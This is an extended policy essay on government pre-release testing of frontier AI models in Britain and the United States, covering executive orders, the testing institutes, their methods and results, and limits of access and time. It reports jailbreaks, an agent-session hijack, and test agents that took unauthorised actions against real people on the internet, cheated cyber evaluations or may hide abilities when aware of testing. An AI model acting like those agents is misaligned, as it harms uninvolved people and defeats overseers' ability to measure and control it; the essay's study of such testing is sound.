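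The classified benchmark did not exist yet, so it cannot have prompted the decision. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Amazon had taken concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. So the government's strongest known action against a frontier model seems to have followed a tip from another company, after the model was already in use.

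Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release.

Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, argues that the order had in practice created an involuntary system of prior approval. The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models would get approval. The two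 cases are good evidence that a developer would find it hard to refuse a request from this White House, but weaker evidence of a licensing system, which would normally have a standard to meet and ways to apply and appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

### A secret framework and a weakened centre

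The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), it provides for testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covered among the things the public still did not know.

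There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A published list of hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass the tests. Those reasons don't apply to the rules about who takes part, how long a review lasts or what happens when it finds a problem.

CAISI had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, ABC News reports. His successor, Chris Fall, held technical meetings in Washington during the dispute with Anthropic and resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, although most of the leading developers are American.

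The centre also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer may want competent testers, but it may also prefer a small, friendly centre to a regulator with power over its products.

The centre changed its name to CAISSI in the autumn, after Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes the order.

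A more important change may have come without announcement. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer contact with the president might bring the centre more influence, and perhaps more money. The account of the request comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

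The halt to publication matters whether or not the critics are right. If the centre published its results, outside researchers could compare them with other tests and notice anything that looked wrong. Without those results, neither the critics nor the centre's defenders have much evidence. The Associated Press contrasts the centre with the government's car safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

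### The request to let Washington test first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

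The explanation makes some sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, since the government would want to repair its systems before more people had access. It also matches the order in section 3(b), where the American government comes before the "other trusted partners". But UK AISI was itself looking for dangerous abilities, and a delay could leave its testers too little time before release. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The company said in its announcement that only certain American organisations had access and that it was working with the government to add foreign partners.

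The request seems to have lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, so that American companies could again give UK AISI early access without defying the White House. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by the Straits Times, notes that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. As far as is known, British testing can now go ahead, but this rests on one newspaper's report. The episode also showed that Britain's access depended on Washington as well as on the companies.

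### Why did an administration hostile to regulation return to testing?

Mythos posed a kind of danger that the administration already took seriously. Trump's officials had dismissed much of the earlier concern about AI safety, but they had always treated attacks on American banks and power supplies as a matter for government. Axios reports that Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive although she did not normally deal with AI policy. The order's timing and contents support this explanation, since it came less than two months after Anthropic announced the model and its benchmark covers only cyber abilities.

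The administration chose testing partly because voluntary tests needed no new law. Axios describes Congress as frozen on AI with the midterm elections approaching, and a president could set up voluntary tests using existing agencies and budgets. He could also do it without admitting to a change of principle. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a federal approach that already relied on voluntary benchmarks and partnerships with industry. The struggle over the May draft shows how little room there was for anything stronger, since even a voluntary review had to be cut from 90 days to 30 before Trump would sign.

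The administration also wanted to use the models itself. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Early access helps with both testing and adoption, because officials who learn what a model can do to an enemy's network also learn how to use it on their own networks. In Britain, too, the government's testing body had grown out of a plan to adopt AI.

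Mythos is the best supported of these explanations for the timing, and the most convincing reason for choosing testing is that it was politically and legally easy. Neither explanation shows that the administration thought testing was enough, and when officials became alarmed in June, they used export controls.

They had also done little to prepare for the work. According to the Brennan Center, CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for the new benchmark, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials since Trump took office. The NSA had escaped the worst cuts but lost leaders in a political purge. The Treasury knew about threats to banks but lacked the expertise to lead a government-wide response to AI. The Commerce Department's centre had been testing frontier models since 2024, but the order gave it no role of its own.

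## What happens in a government test, and what have the tests found?

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both models are now far behind the frontier, but the published results show clearly how a government test works and how much a model's score depends on how testers set up the test.

### What the company lets testers see

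A test begins when a company voluntarily agrees to let the testers use a version of its model for a limited time. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes were then known, describe the Sonnet test in a technical report. Staff connected their software to the model through an API, which lets one program exchange text with another. The API showed them what the model wrote, but not the numbers that make up the model or the data used to train it.

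The company also supplied the version to be tested, which mattered for o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* explains that the version supplied had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. The testers rewrote their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher.

Testing a model's safeguards requires deeper access. When Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, an online commentary, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that UK AISI seemed to have had only shallow access. Its main evidence, that Anthropic hadn't mentioned anything deeper, was weak. By 2025, though, testers were getting more. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both governments' testers access to unreleased safeguards,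 versions of its models with no safeguards, and the scores produced by its classifiers, which are separate programs that look for signs of misuse.

OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal rules on biological misuse, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). UK AISI confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies had shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

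Testing each new model still requires the company's consent. In July 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had given the institute early access to their recent main models, eWeek reports. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House's September request to let American officials test models first covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

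### Choosing the dangers and finding the time

UK AISI gives priority to risks that could do the most damage and to subjects where the state has special knowledge. Ideally, its staff would work out how an ability could lead to harm, decide what level of that ability would be alarming, and only then write tests for it. In October 2024 the institute described this as a long-term aim and said it had begun to identify those levels.

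The joint tests of both models covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The Sonnet test also covered safeguards. For o1, the NSA and CISA helped the American institute with the hacking tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

Testers usually have little time before a release, so the British institute was trying out three levels of effort. The first is automated testing, which takes one to two weeks, including checks and a report. If the results suggest a worrying increase in ability, staff spend another week or two on manual work, such as better elicitation and new attacks. If the increase is large, they move on to full expert red teaming and perhaps a study with human participants, which can take several more weeks. Testing a model at all three levels could therefore take longer than the 30 days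 that Executive Order 14409 allows.

### Questions, then tasks

In the Sonnet test, staff first ran the model on practice tasks. They read the results by hand, looked for anything that had held the model back, and adjusted their prompts and software. Then they ran the full tests and wrote their report. Keeping the practice tasks separate matters because tuning prompts on the real tasks can make a model look more capable than it is.

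Question sets are the quickest tests. The American institute used part of LAB-Bench, a public collection of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical biological research. Human experts with doctorates had also answered the questions. Without tools, Sonnet did much worse than the experts in every category tested except reading tables. With access to biological software, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Testing it only without tools would have led to a much more reassuring conclusion.

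Longer tasks require an agent. The test software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything the model has done so far. It writes out some reasoning and proposes an action, such as running a command. The software carries out the action inside a sandbox, a computer environment separated from the institute's other systems, and adds the result to the record. The cycle repeats until the agent succeeds or runs out of steps.

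The table shows the main agent results from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and the o1 account, with the best comparison model's scores in brackets.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| American test: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| British test: apprentice-level hacking challenges, from a set of 47 | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
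| American test: improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the most humans had achieved | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| British test: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| British test: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Neither model was a clear leap forward. The most notable result came from the American hacking challenges, where o1 solved three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. But its ten-point lead over the next model was a difference of only four challenges out of 40. The institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error, which they calculated from the number of tasks and how much scores varied between them.

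The results of the two tests are also inconsistent. In December, the institutes compared o1 with the upgraded Sonnet and the three models they had compared Sonnet with in November. None of these four models scored above 36% on the British apprentice-level challenges in November, but the best of them scored 46% in December. On the American machine-learning task, Sonnet scored 57% in November, but none of the four scored above 49% in December. If the testers ran all four models each time, at least one model's score changed by eight points or more on both the British challenges and the American task, even though the models were the same. Changes to the agents or to the number of attempts could explain this. The scores can therefore reveal a large jump in ability, but they are a poor basis for ranking similar models.

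### Would the model help a beginner?

Testers also measure how well people perform, because a model's score means little without a comparison. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models with biologists and chemists who hold doctorates or have similar experience. On more than 280 difficult open-ended questions in each subject, the experts averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models first passed the biology experts in early 2024 and later scored about 60% higher than the experts, which implies a score of about 61%. By 2025 every frontier model the institute tested was better than the experts at working out why a laboratory experiment had gone wrong.

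Non-experts matter too, because someone planning an attack may have no training. In one study, UK AISI asked non-experts to write instructions for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure that produces live virus. Some could use a frontier model, while others had only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times higher with the model, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. For example, if one in five people in the internet group had succeeded, slightly more than half of the model group would have.

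This is probably the most useful evidence in the report about biological misuse, because it measures how much the model adds to what people can already find. But writing instructions is only one step towards making a weapon. The institute checked some AI-written instructions in a real laboratory and says that novices with a model's help have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, though it has published less about that work. These studies are slow and need careful design, so the institute cannot run one for every danger or every new model.

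### Attacks on the safeguards

A model's abilities matter less if its safeguards reliably stop people from misusing them. To test the safeguards, red teamers look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. In the Sonnet test, the American institute used publicly available jailbreaks and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The British institute used both public and private jailbreaks and could routinely get past the safeguards. NIST noted that a company may have other protections, so these results could not establish the overall risk.

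By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of harmful request) for every system it had tested. However, some systems had become much harder to attack. The institute compared two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the older model with a publicly known method, while breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new method.

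Progress on safeguards depended mainly on how much work a company put into them. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard test of ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. Within a single model, safeguards were usually stronger against biological misuse than against other kinds.

### Scores have risen quickly

The Trends Report, which covers systems released between 2022 and October 2025, found some of the fastest improvement in hacking. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. Two years later they completed half of them on average, and one model had completed a task that would normally require more than ten years' experience. The length of hacking task that models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. The institute also tested whether models could self-replicate, more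 systematically than ARC Evals had with GPT-4. Success on 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% for two models by the summer of 2025. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves and staying in place.

Those figures are already out of date for hacking. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The following month, a newer version finished it in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the newer version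 also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed one of the simulations.

Part of any increase may come from better testing. When UK AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and prompts around one model, the model's score on a set of practice hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. In July 2026 UK AISI found that models also scored higher when testers let them use more computing power. The same month it reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skill the task was meant to measure. Even so, better testing is unlikely to account for most of the change from rare success at beginners' tasks to frequent success at experts' tasks.

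### What the company and the public learn

The company gets the findings before the public does. Both institutes shared their initial results on Sonnet and o1 with the developers before release and published their accounts afterward. The Sonnet account appeared four weeks after the model's release. OpenAI's own safety report, the *o1 System Card* (2024), came out on the day of release and mentions the government tests, but the institutes did not publish their results until 13 days later.

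The public accounts are also incomplete. UK AISI published no biology results for either model, and it withholds details of its most sensitive tasks to prevent misuse. The Trends Report gives many results without naming the model, so readers cannot tell which company's safeguards failed after 10 minutes. The technical report on Sonnet states that its results should not be taken as an indication of whether the model is "safe or appropriate for release".

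UK AISI still publishes its findings, and often names the models in its 2026 cyber results. In July 2026, it released a joint assessment with the American centre, which found that the model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The American centre has since published much less, as Congress noticed in August. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September.

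### Have the tests changed anything?

Government tests have led to changes in safeguards. The best documented case began in May 2025, when UK AISI started attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. The teams met about once a week. The institute looked for weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the system, and the institute tried again. This continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its products, to others by changing how it enforced its rules, and to others by retraining its classifiers.

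OpenAI says the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. The institute's testers could still find a universal jailbreak, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned ordinary attackers before they succeeded. The testers had inside information and OpenAI had exempted them from account bans, so some of the flaws would have been much harder for outsiders to find.

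The American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. Its staff first thought nobody could exploit them, but then combined them with an attack on the AI model itself and took over the agent's session about half the time. An attacker could have used this to impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The centre had early access to the product but did this testing on the released version, so the example supports continued testing after release as much as testing before it.

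Government testers found a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's usual detection methods. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards in response, instead of just blocking that attack. The testers worked on early safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and continued afterwards.

These accounts are fairly strong evidence that government testing improved safeguards, because the companies admitted specific weaknesses and described what they did about them. NIST also credits the American centre's work with these improvements. But the details come mostly from the companies, which had reason to publicise successful cooperation but no reason to mention any warnings they had ignored.

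There is much less evidence that tests have affected releases, and no clear public case in which a finding by either government body delayed or cancelled one. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 comes closest, but the public doesn't know whether a test result prompted the government's request. The June 2026 export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came after release and apparently followed another company's tip, not a government test. A company could have privately postponed a release after a bad result, since neither side has to disclose one. The agreements that the American centre announced in 2026 were meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", according to Cybersecurity Dive, and don't promise more than that.

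### The tests that reached real people

Testing a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond their task and targeted real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, both in one run, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into publicly used software, but a human reviewer rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm.

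Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and, judging from the figures, went out of bounds in nine of them, or about one in five. That rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible to complete legitimately. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort, and later agents used material that earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent.

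The testers had already given the agents a way onto the internet, so the agents did not break out of the sandbox. UK AISI accepted that it had not reconsidered this decision quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring caught the activity only after it had begun, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute describes this as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover in a "controlled evaluation". That description is generous, because the agents had contacted people who never agreed to take part and the institute had no live monitoring designed for the test.

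OpenAI's models had also broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during another tester's evaluation that month. UK AISI said it would restrict internet access, monitor tests as they ran, and check that tasks could be solved in the intended way. It also planned an independent review by METR. By late September it was studying similar behaviour in simulations, where it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such unauthorised attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

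## Why did testing suit new agencies that had no legal powers?

A government that wanted to act on frontier AI in 2023 could start testing within months, because it needed only specialist staff, computing power and the consent of a few companies. This largely explains why Britain and the United States chose testing. The choice also left the new agencies dependent on the companies whose models they tested.

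### Starting without a law

Britain announced its taskforce in April 2023 and was testing unreleased models by the following February. The European Union chose to legislate, which took longer. It began designing an institution to govern AI in 2021 and opened its AI Office in early 2024 (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The EU's legal duties for model developers were then due to phase in over three years.

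The British agreement with the companies was so informal that when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it, UKTN (2023) could not tell whether it was binding. The Labour Party, then in opposition, promised the same day to require independent testing before release.

A government tester could also offer the secret knowledge that the institute's founding paper had stressed. Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, made the same point to MPs the following week, in evidence printed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said OpenAI had acted responsibly by spending six months testing GPT-4, but he expected competition to shorten companies' own tests because testing delays a product's release.

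Clifford said that Britain's agreements with the companies included "logging-free access", which meant the companies would not use the institute's inputs in future versions of their models. This matters because a tester's questions about weapons can reveal secrets. Clifford has since accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

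Tests also gave ministers something to announce. The Chancellor mentioned the test of an unreleased model in the 2024 Budget. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Mythos and Fable before release. In September, Narayan told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. A testing team can produce a figure like that in weeks, while a regulator's successes are often harms that never happened, which are much harder to show.

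Finally, the institute did not take over any other body's work. In April, Narayan (2026) stated in *Artificial Intelligence* that British policy is to regulate the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use", which leaves them to existing regulators. No British regulator was examining unreleased models for their ability to help someone build a weapon. The American institute became part of NIST, which is not a regulator, and could start on a budget of $10 million.

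### What the other methods would have required

| Form of oversight | What a government would have needed at the start | Who already did related work |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Consent from a few companies, a few dozen specialists and computing power | AI companies and small nonprofits |
| Licensing | A statute, a standard for refusing permission and a way to appeal | Nobody, for general-purpose models |
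| Deployment-context review | Experts on hospitals, banks, schools and other settings, with access to each product | The regulator for each sector |
| Post-market surveillance | Records from AI companies and their customers, and staff to analyse them | Sector regulators and the companies |
| Incident regime | A definition of an incident, people willing or obliged to report, and investigators | Sector regulators and cybersecurity agencies |

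Licensing would have been the hardest to start. A government would have had to pass a law and decide how much risk was too much, and in 2023 it had few tests on which to base refusing a license.

Reviewing each use of AI would have fallen mainly to existing regulators, which were short of money. The British government had announced £10 million to help them respond to AI, a tenth of what the taskforce received at its launch. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) calls this sum "clearly insufficient". One of those regulators, Ofcom, was already busy implementing the new Online Safety Act.

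The institutional explanation is weaker for incident reporting. Although a compulsory system needs a law, an agency could run a voluntary one with little more than a website and some staff to read the reports. The institute's founding paper had even suggested a way for the public to report harms. Perhaps officials gave it low priority because many reports would have concerned hospitals or banks, which other bodies regulate, and because a new reporting service would have produced few results at first. This is only a guess, and another possible explanation is that the AI industry had shaped officials' ideas of which dangers mattered.

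### Three institutes and their critics

Araujo, Fort and Guest compared the British, American and Japanese institutes in October 2024. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate to work on the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. Evaluations were central to their work and supported their research, standards and cooperation with others.

The three were less alike in practice. By then only Britain had published significant work on particular evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans, and the Japanese one intended to use tests developed elsewhere.

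Araujo and colleagues think the lack of legal powers helped the institutes. An agency that makes binding decisions needs procedures to keep them fair and open, and it attracts political fights. Without such powers, the institutes could stay small and move quickly. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, gives a similar account in an article published by CEPA, an American think tank. He credits early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent, and doesn't mention legal powers.

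This is good evidence that testing suited agencies with weak powers, but it can't establish that either led to the other. Araujo and colleagues did not try to explain why governments created the institutes. They suggest that companies cooperated partly because refusing risked stronger enforcement. If so, the voluntary system relied on the possibility of a law, and companies might cooperate less once they stopped expecting one.

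One of three criticisms reported in the same policy brief is that the institutes are too narrow. *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, observed in 2024 that model evaluation had become the dominant approach of Britain's AI safety institute. It objected that developers can game the tests, that the tests cover bias poorly, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in the many places where people use it. Other critics, especially American interest groups, complained that any focus on safety would hold back innovation. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the institutes publish and explain their priorities, which would make the gaps easier to debate but would not fill them.

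Another criticism is that the institutes duplicate some of the work of international standards bodies, and that several of them might run much the same tests. Araujo and colleagues reply that countries could specialise, and that some overlap provides an extra line of defence. Duplication was a fairly minor problem in 2024, since so few governments could test a frontier model at all.

The most serious criticism is that the agencies are too close to industry. Officials who need a company's consent may be reluctant to offend it, and a voluntary arrangement that seems to work may weaken support for a law. Araujo and colleagues recommend that the institutes be transparent and leave regulation to other agencies, although they see some advantage in a single agency with both expertise and power.

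Britain's experience supports the worry that voluntary testing weakens the appetite for a law. In January 2025 the Labour government, which had won power the previous July, agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026 Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, and by then ministers were citing the success of voluntary testing as a reason for caution about changing the system.

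### Did the companies keep their promise?

In April 2024 Politico reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley. MPs on the science committee said this would be "a major concern" if the report was accurate, according to Computer Weekly.

The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was more positive that May. He wrote in a progress report for what is now the AI Security Institute that he had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies, and he cited the test mentioned in the Budget. Both accounts could be true if some companies cooperated and others did not. The public could not tell, because Hogarth did not say which companies had given access.

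In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, said the next government should name any developer that failed to submit its models. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the government declined to publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. The government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, but described this as strengthening the institute's role in voluntary collaboration. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same early access that Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government did not give a running commentary on models being tested.

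Access had clearly improved by July 2026, when Narayan reported early testing of all the recent main models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. In evidence printed in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), he told MPs that no other country outside the United States had such access before release, and that as far as he knew no country had obtained it by law. He credited Britain's access to "state capacity", meaning the institute's skill and its work with the companies. He did not rule out legislation, but wanted anyone proposing it to show that it would work better.

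This is a reasonable argument, and the coverage he described is much better than what Politico reported in 2024. But he was describing three companies, and nine had joined the agreement at Bletchley. He also called Britain's ability to get access "very tenuous", and the White House's request that September confirmed this, because the institute had no legal right to demand to see the models.

The same committee, since renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, returned to the problem that autumn. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concludes that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute had called in July for a regulator that could compel access.

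### Days instead of weeks

A company can give testers access to a model but too little time to test it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators typically had only days with a model. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2024, UK AISI had allowed more time than that for its automated tests alone.

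Some testers made the same complaint to Axios in July 2026, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Often they also had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and they soon reached the company's limit on requests through it. That limit rules out large tests and makes it harder to repeat a task often enough to tell a real ability from luck.

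Good tests were also getting more expensive. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models, received a request for a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. When he raised this with an AI company, it suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

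Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the short windows and limited connections on the voluntary system. Because companies choose whether to give access, he told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side." The testers named in the article work outside government, and a state institute probably has more bargaining power. But UK AISI faced the same shortage of time with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

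Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Narayan that the institute had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "compressed testing window". Narayan replied that the institute had carried out a fairly full set of evaluations and offered to send the committee details, but he did not address the length of the window.

Companies have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that longer tests take up staff time and can delay a release, while deeper access could expose trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards. They think precautions common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, could deal with most of these problems.

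### Should the institute have set standards instead?

Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty AI, a British company that had contracts with the institute, told the Guardian in February 2024 that the institute risked becoming responsible for vetting more models than it could handle. He wanted it to set testing standards that other governments and companies could apply, because that would work on a larger scale.

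Warner was partly right about the workload, since the institute sometimes had to test in a hurry. His company might have gained from a system that gave private testers more work, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

In 2024, though, there was little to standardise, because the institute was still learning which tests worked, largely by running them. A published standard also could not include secret knowledge about weapons.

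An institute could both test models and help develop standards. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop whose participants thought such bodies could evaluate models, develop standards and coordinate outside testers. The American institute drafted guidelines on misuse while preparing its own tests. Britain left formal standards largely to the AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute, but released its Inspect software, which gave others a common way to run evaluations.

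Warner's plan also would not have solved the problem of access. Without a law, a company could ignore the standard or give testers only a few days with the model. The plan is more convincing for subjects such as bias or the accuracy of medical advice, where outsiders can do much of the testing on models already on sale.

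## What can a test before release miss?

More time and better access would improve government tests, but even a well-run test can miss a danger. The testers may fail to bring out an ability the model has, or they may see a different version from the one customers get. A few thousand trials are not enough to catch a rare failure. A test just before release also comes too late to prevent anything that has already gone wrong inside the company.

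### An ability that nobody found

A model that passes a test has the skill being tested, but one that fails might still succeed with different prompts, different tools or more time. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do means little without an account of how testers tried to elicit the ability. It cites Apollo Research's observation that models which fail without tools often succeed with better elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 2024 when testers gave it biological software.

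Average scores can also understate what a model can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a large set of tasks measures how well a model usually does, while someone worried about danger needs to know the best it can do in favourable conditions. An agent may fail a hacking task because it meets a CAPTCHA or a server stops working, which has little to do with its hacking skill. A tester could clear such obstacles by hand for a few long tasks, but not for hundreds. The tester would then cover fewer subjects and might give the model credit for human help, as happened in the TaskRabbit story.

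Developers accept that a model may be able to do more than their tests show. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, which treats any one round of elicitation (drawing out a model's abilities) as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI therefore makes the test as favourable to an attacker as it can, using the most powerful settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best supporting software it has. If it plans to publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model), the framework also calls for training the model further, since outsiders could then do the same. OpenAI says it allows for the remaining uncertainty in its assessments and repeats tests as techniques improve.

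This is a good answer for the first weeks after a release, but a weaker one for the following year. If skilled testers fail with a version that doesn't refuse, a casual user probably won't succeed soon afterwards. Over time, though, people find better prompts and build better tools. UK AISI needed only two weeks to raise one model's hacking score noticeably, and outsiders have much longer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on prompts, tools and the other systems people connect to them.

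*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why better elicitation can't close the gap completely. Tests of behaviour can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but they can't rule out a higher level unless the model cooperates. A model that can draw every distinction the tester draws could answer exactly as a model without the ability would, however hard the tester pushes it. The proof shows that this is possible, but is not evidence that any current model does it. Recent models do often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that this suspicion influenced a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts.

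### The version on sale

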